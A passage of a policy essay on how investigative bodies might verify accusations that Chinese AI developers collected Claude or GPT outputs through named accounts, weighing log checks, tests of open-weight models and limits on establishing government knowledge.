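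RAND's consortium could start without China's consent, which is a considerable advantage. Anthropic could ask for an investigation and give the members its logs to check whether the accounts led to the companies it named. The members could also ask for traffic that Anthropic had judged innocent, to see how its methods dealt with doubtful cases. A finding that the accounts belonged to Moonshot's staff would be a real advance on the present exchange of statements. But the record would be one-sided, since the accused companies could refuse to explain requests that might have been for testing rather than training.

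Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so researchers in the university network could download them in several countries and test whether they reproduce unusual habits of Claude or GPT. But the internet is full of text written by Claude and GPT, and a developer that trained on ordinary web pages would pick up some of the same habits. The researchers would need the training data to tell whether the habits came from web pages or from outputs the developer collected directly. Publishing the account records that point to named employees would also expose private individuals to an accusation that no court had heard.

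None of the four proposed bodies could establish what the Chinese government knew. American agencies would have to show how they inferred its knowledge, which would probably compromise some of their sources. China would have to open its files to foreigners, which it has not done even for the laboratories in Wuhan.
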